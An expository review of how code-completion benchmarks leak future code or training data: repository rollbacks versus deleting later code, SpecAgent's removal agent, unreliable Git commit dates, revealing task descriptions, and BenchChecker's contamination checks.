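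It's unclear whether the gap should grow or shrink as models improve. GPT-4 had the largest gap in points in both languages with the retriever, and the larger Qwen3 model gained about twice as much as the smaller one. Better models may be better at using the hints they find. But GPT-4's relative drop was about average for the seven models. A model that can solve nearly every function using only the rolled-back project has almost nothing to gain from later code, so the gap on any fixed set of tasks must eventually close.

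Running today's models on the original 400 functions would not reliably measure the gap, because the models may have memorised those functions. Memorised functions tend to pass in both settings, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Repeating the experiment properly would require newer functions, each with both versions of its project.

### When the latest version has less to offer

Zheng and colleagues attribute the functions in the "lost" columns to a second fault of the latest version, which they call useful context missing. Projects usually grow, so the latest version should offer more help, but it also lacks code that someone has since deleted or changed. This error makes models look worse than they are and partly cancels the effect of future context leakage.

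One example is a function named `Migration` from January 2015, which builds a class, also named `Migration`, that describes a database table. The project already had a class of that name with very similar contents, but a programmer deleted it the day the function was added. A retriever that searches the snapshot from before the change can find the old class and put it into the prompt. A retriever that searches the latest version returns something irrelevant because the old class is gone.

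In this example, the author seems to have reorganised old code by moving a class into a function. If so, the rolled-back project contains much of the answer and the task is close to copying, as it might have been with `data_loader.py`. A rollback can therefore also make a task easier than it would be with the latest version.

The paired counts give a rough idea of how common such cases are. Later code brought a total of 122 gains and 23 losses in Python across the seven models, and 95 gains and 38 losses in Java. GPT-3.5-Turbo's result changed on 30 Java functions, 20 in one direction and 10 in the other, but its score reflects only the net difference of 10, so the published gap understates how much the choice of snapshot matters for individual tasks.

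Some losses may come from random variation rather than deleted code. A model that samples its output will sometimes solve a function on one attempt and fail on the next with the same prompt. The McNemar test allows for this, because random changes should go in both directions equally often, but it can't identify which of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 10 losses were random. Running each setting twice and counting the functions whose result changes would give an estimate of how often this happens.

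Code that has changed since the target was written can also cause a model to make errors. Suppose the author of the expenses project rewrites `load(path)` in May to require a currency as a second argument. If a model is given the May version while it completes a function from April, it will probably supply the currency, and the call will fail in the April project.

Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of error directly in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, although with context that was too old instead of too new. They collected 17 helper functions from five well-known Python projects, each with a commit that changed its arguments. The models had to write a call to the helper after seeing its old version, its new version, both or neither, and the prompt didn't indicate which version was current.

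When shown only the old version, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote an outdated call in 15 of the 17 cases and gpt-4.1-mini in 13. Neither model wrote any outdated calls when shown only the new version. They also wrote none when shown no version, but each got just one call right. The old version therefore replaced errors caused by missing information with calls that look correct but match a function that no longer exists. When the prompt included both versions, outdated calls fell to 4 of 17 for the Qwen model and 5 for gpt-4.1-mini.

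Seventeen cases are enough to show that the effect exists. The Qwen model's 15-to-0 split and its $p$ value are the same as GPT-4's in Python on HumanEvo. But seventeen cases are too few to show how often the effect occurs in practice, and Weng and colleagues designed the task to give the model little other information to use. Still, if models follow whichever version of a helper they see, a benchmark that supplies the latest version will count some correct reasoning as failure.

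### Which later code helps?

Zheng and colleagues also took the context from a series of intermediate versions, each further from the moment when the target was committed. The gap to the rolled-back score widened as the project evolved. The amount of inflation therefore depends on when the benchmark's builders downloaded the project. Two teams using the same target functions and the same model could get different scores if they downloaded the project two years apart. "The latest version" is a fixed condition only if the builders record which commit they used.

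We would expect the gap to widen if later code is the cause, but the widening doesn't show which kind of later code is responsible. It could be code that calls the target, like `backup.py` in the expenses project, or code that resembles the target without calling it. In the Django example from HumanEvo, the target was `register_lookup`, and the later function, `register_instance_lookup`, begins with almost the same lines. A programmer may well have copied `register_lookup` to write the later function, so the model could reconstruct the target from the copy.

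Callers and similar code should widen the gap on different timescales. People usually write a function because they need it, so its callers often arrive with it or soon after. If callers were the main source of the gap, most of it should appear within the first few versions. Similar code can keep accumulating for years, so a steadily widening gap is weak evidence that similar code is the main source. The evidence is weak because new callers can also appear at any time.

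Some of the gain might also come simply from the project's growth, with no particular connection between the later code and the target. A larger project gives the retriever more snippets to choose from, and the best of 10,000 snippets will usually match a description better than the best of 2,000. One could test this by padding the rolled-back project with code of the same age from similar projects until it is as large as the latest version. If the score rose by nearly as much, size would be the main explanation.

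The rollback may also remove slightly too much. A pull request that adds a function often adds the helpers it calls, and the snapshot from before the change contains neither. The latest version contains the helpers unless someone has deleted them. If the developer wrote the helpers before the function, they aren't future code, but their absence still lowers the rolled-back score. This would most affect functions that depend on other project code, which is where Zheng and colleagues found the largest drops in score.

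The 8 points that GPT-4 lost in Python are therefore the combined effect of replacing one snapshot with another. This includes the effects of callers, similar code, a larger project and missing helpers, offset by whatever the latest version had lost through deletions and changes. The combined effect is the relevant number for someone choosing between the two snapshots. Measuring the effect of callers and tests alone would require removing only the code that refers to the target from the latest version.

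## Can the later code be deleted instead of rolling the repository back?

Instead of rolling a project back, benchmark builders can keep its latest version and delete the target along with some or all of the code that refers to it. This method needs no commit history, and every task from a project can run in the same software environment. The main difficulty is finding everything that reveals the target.

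### How much to delete

The simplest method deletes only the target, the function the model must write. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used it in *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* to build REPOCOD, a benchmark of 980 functions from 11 popular Python projects. They remove the body of each function, keep its signature (the line with its name and arguments) and description, and score the model's version with the project's own tests. Everything else stays, including the target's callers and the tests. When Chen, Imani and Ahmed (2026) tested a new retrieval system on REPOCOD in *ProjAgent*, they also removed only the target functions from the code it searches.

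*RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also leaves the code below the target out of the prompt. Even if position were a reliable guide to age, this would remove only a minor source of leakage. Where GPT-3.5-Turbo completed a line correctly with RepoCoder's snippets but not without them, about 3% of those snippets came from elsewhere in the target's own file, while 46% came from files in the same folder. It is unclear from the paper whether the retriever could still return code from below the target, so the 3% may include some.

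Code in other files can also help the model. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo complete calls to functions defined in the project. Its exact match rose from 34% to 56% when they added other calls to the same function to the prompt. Some of those calls were probably older than the target and some newer, and hiding the rest of the target's file doesn't separate them. More recently, Wang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues have dropped that restriction and treat the code below the target as available.

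A more thorough method is to find the target's callers by static analysis, which examines code without running it, and delete the calls. Ma and colleagues use a small example to show why this isn't enough. One file defines two functions, `compute()` and `save()`, and a second file calls both. Suppose `save()` is the target and a script deletes the line that calls it. The second file then looks like this:

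```python
from target_file import compute, save

def run():
    y = compute(42)
    print(y)
    # saving to disk
    print("saved")
```

The import, the comment and the printed message still reveal `save()`. The first file also still lists `save` among the names that other files can import. A more careful script could fix the import and the list, because both contain the exact name. But no rule of syntax connects the message `"saved"` with the function `save()`, and a script that deleted every similar word would also destroy unrelated code. Ma and colleagues therefore used an agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, to do the deletion.

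### The function-removal agent

SpecAgent needs repositories free of later code more than most completion systems do. Because suggestions in a code editor have to appear quickly, it analyzes each file in advance and stores 12 pieces of context for it. In the main experiments, nine of these come from the rest of the project, and three are guesses at functions the programmer might add next. These guesses are much easier to make if the project already contains calls to a function that isn't supposed to exist yet.

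For each REPOCOD task, a parser first lists the places that seem to refer to the target function. A separate function-removal agent receives this list and edits a copy of the project. It is instructed to delete the function, delete or rewrite every call, remove imports that are no longer needed, and keep all files syntactically valid. The agent can delete a call that is on its own line, but it must rework the surrounding code if the call is inside a condition or an assignment. The instructions also forbid comments about the removal, since these would be clues too.

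They are less strict about existing comments. The agent has to preserve comments outside the deleted code, and `# saving to disk` could easily count as one. The agent has to judge whether to remove such a comment.

After an automatic syntax check, a second agent searches the edited project for traces of the target and scores the removal from 0 to 5. A 5 means that the definition is gone and no suspicious calls remain, while a 4 allows calls to clearly unrelated functions with the same name. The first agent keeps trying until the score is at least 4.

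The scale covers definitions and calls but has no criterion for telltale comments, messages or copied code. Ma and colleagues also want the edited project to keep working, but neither agent's instructions include running the project's tests.

An example from Ma and colleagues shows what information can remain after the deletion. The target is `color_palette()`, from the plotting library seaborn, and another file, `axisgrid.py`, calls it several times. The agent deleted the function and its calls, then added a helper named `_process_palette()` to `axisgrid.py` because that file still needed colours. They present this as a way to keep the file working without leaking anything.

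However, the helper begins with almost the same lines as the deleted function. Both use the current colour cycle if the caller supplies no palette, take the number of colours from the palette's length if the caller gives no number, and handle a non-string palette in a separate branch. A call to `color_palette()` would only have shown how to use the function, whereas the helper contains the first part of the answer. It could still earn a 5, because neither the definition nor any call under the old name remains.

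The agent has to remove what the function does while preserving the code that depends on it, and these goals conflict here. A rollback avoids this conflict, because any version of `axisgrid.py` from before the target was added would normally have worked without it. We can't tell from one example how often the agent left copies behind in the other 979 tasks, but an automatic search for near copies of each target would be an easy way to check.

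### Results with and without later code

With SpecAgent's context from the cleaned repositories, Qwen3-8B passed the tests for 27.86% of the functions, compared with 16.22% with no context from other files and 17.65% with the best of five conventional retrieval methods. The conventional methods searched the uncleaned repositories, where they could find callers and tests. So later code can't explain SpecAgent's lead unless the cleaned repositories contain many leftovers like `_process_palette()`.

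To see how much later code would help SpecAgent itself, Ma and colleagues also ran it on the uncleaned repositories. They did this once with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, as the agent that gathers the context, and once with the open model Qwen3-Coder. The last column converts the differences into functions out of 980:

| Agent | Completion model | Cleaned | Later code present | Extra functions solved |
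|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-8B | 27.86% | 30.92% | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.96% | 34.29% | 62 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-8B | 20.20% | 24.08% | 38 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.69% | 27.14% | 24 |

Scores were higher with later code in all four comparisons. The larger completion model gained more when Claude gathered the context, but the smaller one gained more when Qwen3-Coder gathered it, so these results don't establish that stronger completion models benefit more from leaks.

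Ma and colleagues don't report how many functions changed result in each direction, which the McNemar test requires, but the totals limit how many could have changed. If $n$ results changed and each was equally likely to go in either direction, the net difference would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$. For the gain of 62 functions, $n$ can be at most $274 + 336 = 610$, which would mean the model solved no function in both runs. Even then, the gain would be 2.5 standard deviations ($p \approx 0.01$). The gain of 24 is less secure, because it would miss the usual 0.05 threshold if more than about 150 results changed.

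Besides the later code, the two settings differ in when the agent gathers context. For the cleaned repositories, it does this before the programmer starts on the function, and its prompts contain the rest of the target file but not the target's signature or description. For the runs with later code, it does this at the moment of completion. The conventional retrievers also work at that moment, and they use the signature and description as their search query. The paper doesn't specify whether SpecAgent's agent also received the signature and description in the runs with later code. The completion model receives both in every run.

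If the agent did see the signature, part of the gain does not come from leakage. An agent that knows the programmer has just typed `def save(entries, path):` can use all three guesses on that function, and a real editor would have this information too. Nobody has separated the two effects by showing the agent the signature in a cleaned repository. The gains of 2.4 to 6.3 points are therefore a rough estimate of leakage, which could be too high because of the signature or too low because of leftovers in the cleaned files.

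In the cleaned setting, the agent also learns from its prompts that a function is missing from the file, a hint that no programmer's project contains. Seaborn's code was very probably in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data, and the model may have memorized which function `palettes.py` should contain. Qwen3-8B scored 22.35% with Claude's guesses as the only added context, compared with 20.92% with retrieved context alone. Some of those guesses may come from memorized code, which neither deleting the later code nor rolling back the repository would prevent.

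### Deletion compared with a rollback

Even a perfect removal agent would produce a recent version of the project with one function missing, rather than the version the target's author worked on. That state probably never existed. Later code stays if the agent can't trace a connection between it and the target. For example, an agent that follows references would probably not delete Django's `register_instance_lookup`.

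Deletion can also remove too much. Suppose someone added a call to `save()` in the middle of a function that is older than `save()`. The correct edit would restore the function's earlier text, which the agent has to guess from the current text. Deletion also can't bring back code that someone has since removed, such as the old `Migration` class in HumanEvo.

In one respect, deletion is more consistent than pairing an old target with the latest version of its project. REPOCOD's targets, helper functions and tests all come from the same version, so a model doesn't lose points for calling a helper with its current arguments.

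Ma and colleagues list the artificial repositories as the main limitation of their work and acknowledge performance may differ in real use. They had considered HumanEvo, the only public benchmark they knew of that dealt with future context leakage, but couldn't get its software environment to run.

A serious practical argument for deletion is that it needs only one environment per project. Older versions of a project often need older versions of other software, so Zheng and colleagues had to identify dependencies by hand and build an environment for each version they tested. Deletion also works when the history is missing or useless, for example when a company has put years of work into Git as a single commit. Rolling back past that commit would leave an empty folder.

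But a rollback is easier to specify. A commit identifier determines every file in the snapshot, while two runs of a removal agent may produce different edits, so other researchers need the edited files to repeat the test. Chen and colleagues found that SpecAgent's replication package was unavailable and rebuilt the system from the paper's description. Their version scored 34.52% on REPOCOD with a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, but they don't say whether they cleaned the repositories first, so it is unclear whether that score is comparable to the 28% results or the inflated ones.

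Nobody appears to have tried both deletion and rollback on the same functions. HumanEvo would suit this comparison because scores already exist for the latest and the rolled-back versions. A removal agent could delete the later code from the latest versions, and the new scores would show how much of the rollback's effect deletion can reproduce.

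## How far can commit dates and commit boundaries be trusted?

A rollback relies on the dates Git records for each commit and the pointers from each commit to its parent to establish what came before the target. The pointers are much more reliable than the dates, but they only put whole commits in order. Even a correct snapshot can't prevent leaks from the target's own file or from the task description.

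### Two dates on every commit

Each commit has an author date, when someone originally made the change, and a committer date, when someone last modified the commit. The two are usually identical but differ when programmers rewrite their commits, as Flint, Chauhan and Dyer explain in *Pitfalls and Guidelines for Using Time-Based Git Data* (2022). Rebasing, for example, re-creates a series of commits on top of a different parent.

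Suppose the expenses project's author commits `save()` on 10 March on a separate branch (a parallel line of work), and on 20 March a colleague commits a new file, `currency.py`, to the main branch. On 25 March the author rebases, which replaces the `save()` commit with a new one whose parent is the colleague's commit. The new commit keeps the author date of 10 March, but its committer date is 25 March.

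The earlier date is safer to compare with a training cutoff. If the separate branch was public, a model with a cutoff of 15 March may have trained on `save()`, even though the committer date is ten days later. A benchmark that checks only the committer date would treat the function as new, which can raise the model's score.

The two dates are easy to mix up. *Changing the Timestamp of a Previous Git Commit*, a developer's blog post, points out that Git's log displays the author date but its `--since` and `--until` options filter by the committer date. A list of commits since January can therefore include some that show December dates.

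Squash merging loses more information because it replaces all the commits of a pull request with a single new commit on the main branch. A helper written on Monday and a function written on Friday then share one date, often the merge date, and no snapshot on the main branch contains one without the other.

When a project moves to Git from an older system, a conversion program supplies the commit dates and may get them wrong. Flint and colleagues found 3,576 commits in Java projects dated exactly 1 January 1970, the zero point of the clock many computers use. They could check the messages of 3,153 suspiciously old commits, and 90% contained a tag from git-svn, a program that connects Git with the older system Subversion.

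Copies of projects can make old code look new. According to *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022), cloned projects typically adopt patches from the original by rebasing, so their commit history doesn't accurately show when a patch arrived. Long Code Arena excludes forks, but GitHub labels a copy as a fork only if someone made it with GitHub's fork feature. The data that Flint and colleagues used also excluded labelled forks, but still contained two apparent copies of parts of OpenJDK 8, with 223 faulty commits between them.

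Users can also set either the author date or the committer date by hand, in the formats listed in Git's *Date Formats*. In *doc*, a change to Git's manual, Haugsbakk warns against an option that copies the author date into the committer date, because Git assumes that a commit's committer date is never earlier than its parent's.

### How often are the dates wrong?

Flint and colleagues searched for commits that violate this assumption, meaning that at least one parent has a later committer date than the commit itself. These are their results for projects on GitHub:

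| Language | Projects examined | Projects with out-of-order commits | Out-of-order commits | Median difference from the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 282,781 | 3,967 | 13,599 | 7.9 hours |
| Kotlin | 499,645 | 1,754 | 2,635 | 2.7 hours |
| Python | 100,940 | 1,376 | 12,275 | 11.1 hours |

Such errors are rare among the nearly 40 million commits in the three collections. They are also concentrated, with two repositories accounting for 6,661 of the faulty commits. An earlier version of the study, *Escaping the Time Pit* (2021), counted 26,252 out-of-order commits in Java. The 2022 version excludes exact duplicates.

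Flint and colleagues' search finds a wrong date only if that date puts a commit before its parent. If a lone programmer's clock always runs a week slow, every date is wrong but the commits stay in order, so the search misses the errors. Flint and colleagues also left out merge commits because they produced many false alarms, and they acknowledge that this may have hidden some real errors. The true number of wrong dates is therefore higher than the number they found.

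The short differences suggest badly set clocks and time zones. In one project, a commit made on GitHub's website is timestamped 5:56 pm, but its parent, apparently made on the programmer's own computer, is timestamped 6:39 pm.

A commit date that is off by a few hours hardly matters when a model's developer gives the training cutoff only to the nearest month. It matters more when a benchmark cuts a project's history at a date, because code from after the cut may end up in the context and raise scores. A few hours of extra code will rarely raise them much, but a commit misdated to 1970 falls before every cut, however recent its code is.

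Future dates are rarer, but commits that carry them would get past a cutoff check. The Java data, which dates from 2015, contained 11 commits dated 2025, 2027 or 2037. A check for tasks newer than a model trained in 2026 would accept the ones dated 2027 and 2037, even though their code was public by 2015. If the model had memorized that code, its score would be too high.

Flint and colleagues recommend discarding commits from before 2014, which by their calculation removes almost 98% of the faulty ones. That figure may not apply to recent commits, which are the ones benchmark builders mostly want. The Java data could contain hardly any errors from 2014 onward, while the Kotlin data has 2,635 out-of-order commits even though Kotlin's first stable release came only in 2016.

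Choosing popular projects helps more. Only 338 of the faulty commits in the three languages came from projects with at least 1,000 stars, but 17 of those were in Scrapy, a Python project with more than 41,000 stars.

### Why the parent link is safer

A computer or a person writes the date into a commit, and either can get it wrong. The parent link is much harder to get wrong. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025), in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, explain that Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents, which include its parents' identifiers. A programmer therefore can't create a commit until its parents exist, and a slow clock doesn't change this order even though it makes the date wrong.

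According to the Git project's design notes, dates are only a clue to ancestry. If commit A has an earlier date than commit B, then A "probably" doesn't descend from B, but only the chain of parents can confirm this. In its default order, Git's log may list commits out of sequence when clocks disagree. A benchmark builder should therefore read the parent from the commit itself rather than assume it is the next entry in the log, which may also belong to a different branch.

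*Library Adoption Dynamics in Software Teams* (2020) follows parent links for the same reason, and gives an example of another complication, in which a programmer commits code on Monday, commits more on Wednesday, and restores Monday's version on Friday. If someone later puts Wednesday's code back, Git records it as a new addition. A benchmark would then have an old function with a new date, and other code in the project may have copied that function in the meantime. Searching the earlier history for the target's text would catch such cases.

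The parent link proves that the parent's snapshot existed before the programmer created the target's commit in its present form, but not that every line in the snapshot is older than the target. After the rebase in the expenses project, the parent of the commit with `save()` contains `currency.py`, which the colleague wrote ten days after `save()`. Rolling back to the parent therefore leaves a small amount of future context leakage.

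If the parent snapshot contains code newer than the target function, that code could raise scores if it happens to resemble the target. Calls to the target are less of a concern, since the parent snapshot doesn't define the function and a file that called it would usually fail. Benchmark builders could look for affected tasks by checking whether the parent commit has a later author date than the target's commit.

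Rewriting history can also remove commits that a benchmark depends on. A commit's identifier depends on its parents' identifiers, so changing one commit changes the identifiers of all its descendants. Rapaport and colleagues compared successive archived copies of 111 million public repositories and found that commits had disappeared from 1.1% of them, and from 3.3% of those with at least 1,000 stars. They could detect only changes between two visits by the archive, so the real figures are higher.

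In repositories with at least 100 stars, 56% of the alterations to commit history were in pull request branches and only 1.8% were in main branches. A missing commit doesn't change published scores, but it can prevent others from reproducing them. Publishing the snapshot's files along with the commit identifier, as Long Code Arena does, avoids this problem.

### A commit can contain days of work

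Git doesn't record the order in which a programmer wrote the contents of a commit. Suppose the expenses project's author had written `ledger.py` on Monday and `backup.py` on Thursday, then committed them together. A rollback for a target in `backup.py` would also remove `ledger.py`, which the author had open while writing `backup.py`, so the model would have to guess the names `load` and `save`.

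In Long Code Arena's large set, 1,322 of the 9,631 scored lines (14%) depend on code from the same commit. JetBrains Research's description page for the set, *LCA Project Level Code Completion*, classes these lines as "committed". A squash merge makes the problem worse by combining a whole pull request into one commit.

As in HumanEvo, missing helpers should lower scores, though the size of the effect is unclear. The developer may have written some helpers after the lines that call them, so their absence would be correct in those cases. CodeLlama-7B scored highest on these lines in the large set, perhaps because it could copy the names from earlier in the same file.

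Adding the commit's other files to the context would restore the helpers, but it could also bring in callers and tests. The builders could partly solve this by adding only the files that the target's file depends on. If the target is in `backup.py`, which depends on `ledger.py`, they could add `ledger.py`. If the target is `save()` in `ledger.py`, they should leave out `backup.py`. This wouldn't work for two files that call each other, and it would sometimes supply a helper that the author hadn't written yet.

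### Imports and the text after the gap

The parent snapshot supplies the other files, but the target's own file often comes from the target's commit, complete except for the missing piece. In Long Code Arena, that file includes its import lines. Suppose the target is the line `save(entries, path + ".bak")` in `backup.py`. The file begins with `from ledger import load, save`, and the line just above the target calls `load`. A model can easily infer that it should call `save` next.

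When programmers write their imports first, the imports are a fair hint to the model. But some programmers write the call first and add the import afterwards, or let their editor add it. The import is then future code, and showing it to the model raises the score.

*Enhancing Project-Specific Code Completion by Inferring Internal API Information* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProjBench, a benchmark that hides such imports. Its 4,000 tasks come from ten Python and ten Java projects created after 1 January 2024, with 200 target lines from each project. Each target line uses something the project defines in another file. The researchers mask the import if the target line is the first in its file to use that definition. If an earlier line already uses it, they keep the import, because the programmer would have needed it by then.

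For programmers who do write imports first, masking removes real context and makes scores too low. In ProjBench, Deng and colleagues exclude lines whose references appear word for word in another file, but they don't describe rolling the projects back, so later code can still help a model indirectly.

Deng and colleagues didn't measure the effect of masking imports by testing one method with and without it. The closest comparison is with RepoFuse, an existing system. RepoFuse finds relevant definitions through import lines, so they left the imports visible for it. On ProjBench, it still scored about 5 to 7 points lower in exact match than their own method, which worked without the masked imports. RepoFuse was within a point of RepoCoder, which doesn't use imports for its search, in Python and about 2 points behind it in Java.

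Visible imports didn't give RepoFuse a decisive advantage. But these systems also search projects differently, and a better search could hide a considerable benefit from imports. Running RepoCoder on the same lines with and without masking would measure that benefit directly.

The text after the gap can leak too. Suppose the commit that added `save()` also added this function below it:

```python
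def save_all(ledgers):
    for path, entries in ledgers.items():
        save(entries, path)
```

If a model has to fill in `save()` and its context includes a later function that calls `save()`, that call reveals the name and the order of the arguments. Long Code Arena avoids this leak by hiding everything below the target line. Gap-filling benchmarks, such as the one from the JetBrains and Mistral competition, show the text on both sides of the gap.

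Showing the model the text below the gap is realistic when the programmer is editing an old file, since much of that text was already there. Git can identify this older text, because any line below the gap that also appears in the parent commit's version of the file is safe to show. The order in which the commit's new lines were written is unknown. Testing a model with and without these new lines would give a range for its score. The higher score may be inflated by leakage, and the lower one may be the result of hiding lines the programmer had already written.

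Ustalov and colleagues report that several teams in the competition also used the text after the gap to search for context, collecting names from both sides of the gap and looking up their definitions. SpareCodeComplete, the winner for Kotlin, built its search queries partly from the difference between the current file and its previous version. That difference can include lines that the programmer wrote after the missing code, so later code could also have raised the team's score in this way.

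### Task descriptions based on the finished change

Many benchmarks also give the model a task description. If someone writes this description after seeing the finished code, it can contain details that nobody knew beforehand. A rollback can't remove these details because they aren't in the repository.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation*, tested how much the task description matters. As with the other tasks from DragonFly and React, models worked from a frozen snapshot and had to name the files that later pull requests changed. The researchers used a language model to turn the pull requests into descriptions with four levels of detail, and tested three Claude models. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of the named files that the pull request changed) and recall (the share of the changed files that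 the model named) in the same way as chrF.

These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the three:

| Description | Contents | DragonFly | React |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Little more than the pull request's title | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Concise | The type of problem and the affected component | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Contextual | Also the function of the code, how people use it or how it fails | 0.72 | 0.61 |
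| Guided | Also partial hints about the solution, taken from the pull request | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The snapshots and tasks were the same throughout, so the difference comes from the descriptions. On DragonFly, Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest model, scored 0.68 with guided descriptions, higher than the 0.55 Opus 4.6 scored with concise ones. On React, the average share of answers with no correct file across the three models fell from 60.2% with minimal descriptions to 3.5% with guided ones.

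Not all of this increase is leakage, since a pull request's title is often too short to work from and a colleague asking for a change would normally explain what is wrong. The increase from contextual to guided descriptions, 0.08 on DragonFly and 0.20 on React, is more suspicious. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that guided descriptions can reveal likely components, functions or ways to fix the problem, and they recommend contextual descriptions as the main setting.

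Even those may reveal too much for this task. One of their examples is a request to fix a bug in metadata parsing "within the DatasetLoader module". A user who reports a crash may not know which module is responsible, and the benchmark scores models on finding the right files. The module name would help less if the model also had to write the fix.

HumanEvo's descriptions also came after the code, since programmers rewrote them for existing functions. Any hints in the descriptions were the same for the latest and rolled-back versions of a project, so hints alone can't explain the difference between the two scores, though they could have made both too high.

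An issue report written before the change is a safer source, but people sometimes edit these reports later or add the solution in a comment, so they need checking too. *SWE-Time* (2026), a benchmark with 1,661 cases from 65 repositories, includes tasks that give the model only the files from before the change and a cleaned-up issue report, not the pull request that fixed the issue. People review every case for indirect hints about the answer.

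## Does a recent commit date show that a model never trained on the code?

A recent commit date makes training contamination less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the code may be copied from older code, or the model may have trained on data from after its stated cutoff. If the commit is older than the cutoff, the date offers no protection, and the benchmark's builders have to hope that the code changed before anyone collected it.

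### Does old code disappear in time?

Bogomolov and colleagues concede that code completion is the most prone to memorization of the six tasks in Long Code Arena, but they rely partly on the hope that later edits will keep some of the completion targets out of the training data. If the author of the expenses project rewrites `save()` in May, for example, a company that downloads the project in June gets only the new version.

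Long Code Arena needs this argument because its dates alone don't rule out leakage. Its builders tested models from the Code Llama and DeepSeek Coder families, which were introduced in papers from August 2023 and January 2024. The models' training data could therefore extend well past the benchmark's starting date of 1 January 2022. Code Llama could have trained on a file written in March 2022, though not on one written in October 2023. Zheng and colleagues, who tested some of the same models, acknowledge the risk of contamination for HumanEvo. The same risk must apply to Long Code Arena's targets from 2022, unless the code had in fact disappeared.

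In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) provide the most direct evidence on whole files. They searched an archive of nearly all public version histories for the 583 million distinct file versions in The Stack v2, a public training dataset with a September 2023 cutoff. They found that 58% of these versions had never been modified after creation.

That figure probably overstates how stable Long Code Arena's files are. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that the unmodified files belong to software that hardly anyone uses. Long Code Arena includes only projects with long commit histories, whose programmers presumably edit their files more often. However, the benchmark scores single lines. If someone changes 20 lines of a 400-line file, Git stores a new version, but the other 380 lines can still appear in the training data exactly as they do in the benchmark.

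Old versions of code can also reach the training data after a project has replaced them. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that 17% of the file versions in The Stack v2 had a newer version in at least one public project. Many of these older versions were probably included because another project had kept a copy.

### How BenchChecker looks for a patch in the training data

BenchChecker, a detection method by Wu and colleagues, tests the argument in more detail. It covers bug-fixing benchmarks, in which a model has to repair a real bug and the target is the patch, the change a programmer made to fix it. Most developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so the method checks whether the model trained on the project and whether the patch was still in the project at the training cutoff. If both are true, it flags the task as contaminated.

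For the first question, BenchChecker gives the model pieces of code from the project and checks whether it can supply the next word. Supplying an ordinary word would prove little, so each query must meet three criteria. The snippet must occur more than once in the project, because models memorize repeated text more easily. The missing word must be rare in other projects. The code before it must also make the word hard to predict, which Wu and colleagues check with a small model that has memorized less. They collect many answers to each query and count a hit if any contains the missing word.

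A model will sometimes guess the word without having seen the project. Let $P_0$ be the probability of such a lucky hit, $n$ the number of queries and $k$ the number of hits. If the model never trained on the project, the probability of at least $k$ hits is

$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} P_0^{\,i} (1 - P_0)^{n-i}.$$

A small $p$ is evidence that the project was in the training data, but $p$ depends heavily on $P_0$. In their tuning experiments, Wu and colleagues got the best results with a $P_0$ of about 0.08 for Python and 0.2 for Java, whose code is more repetitive and so easier to guess. Five hits in 20 queries would give $p = 0.02$ with the Python value, which is fairly strong evidence, but $p = 0.37$ with the Java value, which is very weak evidence.

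The formula also treats the queries as independent, although snippets from one project often resemble each other. Wu and colleagues remove near-duplicates to reduce this problem, and they give more weight to hits on rare and unpredictable words.

BenchChecker answers the second question without using the model. It takes the project's last snapshot before the training cutoff and checks whether the patch already appears in the function it modifies. The comparison ignores comments and formatting, and accepts lines that are similar enough in meaning. If the result is inconclusive, BenchChecker puts the snapshot's code into the faulty version of the project in place of the patch and runs the benchmark's tests. If they pass, the snapshot contains an equivalent fix.

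Looking at one snapshot is a shortcut, because training data can come from a longer period. Suppose a company collects code from 1 May to 10 June and gives 15 June as its cutoff. The result then depends on when the patch entered the project and when it left:

| Patch in the project | In the training data? | BenchChecker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| From March, and still there on 15 June | Yes | Contaminated |
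| From 12 June, and still there on 15 June | No | Contaminated (false alarm) |
| From March until 20 May | Yes | Clean (missed) |
| From March until 20 April | No | Clean |

Long Code Arena's argument holds only for code that disappeared before collection began, like the patch removed on 20 April. Even that code may end up in the training data if the company also trains on full commit histories, as some developers do. In that case, Wu and colleagues recommend excluding every task from any project in the model's training data.

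To test BenchChecker, Wu and colleagues used three open models that they describe as trained on The Stack v2, so that they could check whether each task was in the training data. That description is doubtful for StarCoder and CodeGen2, because the papers that introduced them appeared in May 2023, four months before the dataset's cutoff. The results for StarCoder2 are more reliable. With that model, BenchChecker detected 98% of the contaminated tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 Python tasks, and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean ones. On Defects4J, a Java benchmark, the corresponding figures were 75% and 5%.

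### Most patches stay in the project

Wu and colleagues also checked by hand how many patches from six bug-fixing benchmarks were in The Stack v2:

| Benchmark | Language | Tasks | Patch in The Stack v2 | Patch in The Stack v2 but gone from the project's cutoff snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Python | 500 | 78.9% | 3.2% |
| BugsInPy | Python | 500 | 67.0% | 3.3% |
| BugSwarm | Python | 170 | 77.0% | 3.5% |
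| Multi-SWE-bench | Java | 128 | 62.4% | 10.8% |
| Defects4J | Java | 835 | 71.8% | 10.2% |
| GrowingBugs | Java | 1,839 | 78.0% | 11.6% |

Between 62% and 79% of the patches were in a single public dataset. The last column shows that the dataset still contained some of the patches that their own projects had dropped. They remained because the dataset included outdated copies of the projects, and such copies are more common in Java.

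A patch can also survive in a different file. In Jackson Databind, a Java library for converting data, a fix added a check for dangerous class names to one file. Programmers later moved the check to a new file and left only a call to it in the original. BenchChecker missed this patch, although training on the library would have exposed a model to the logic of the fix.

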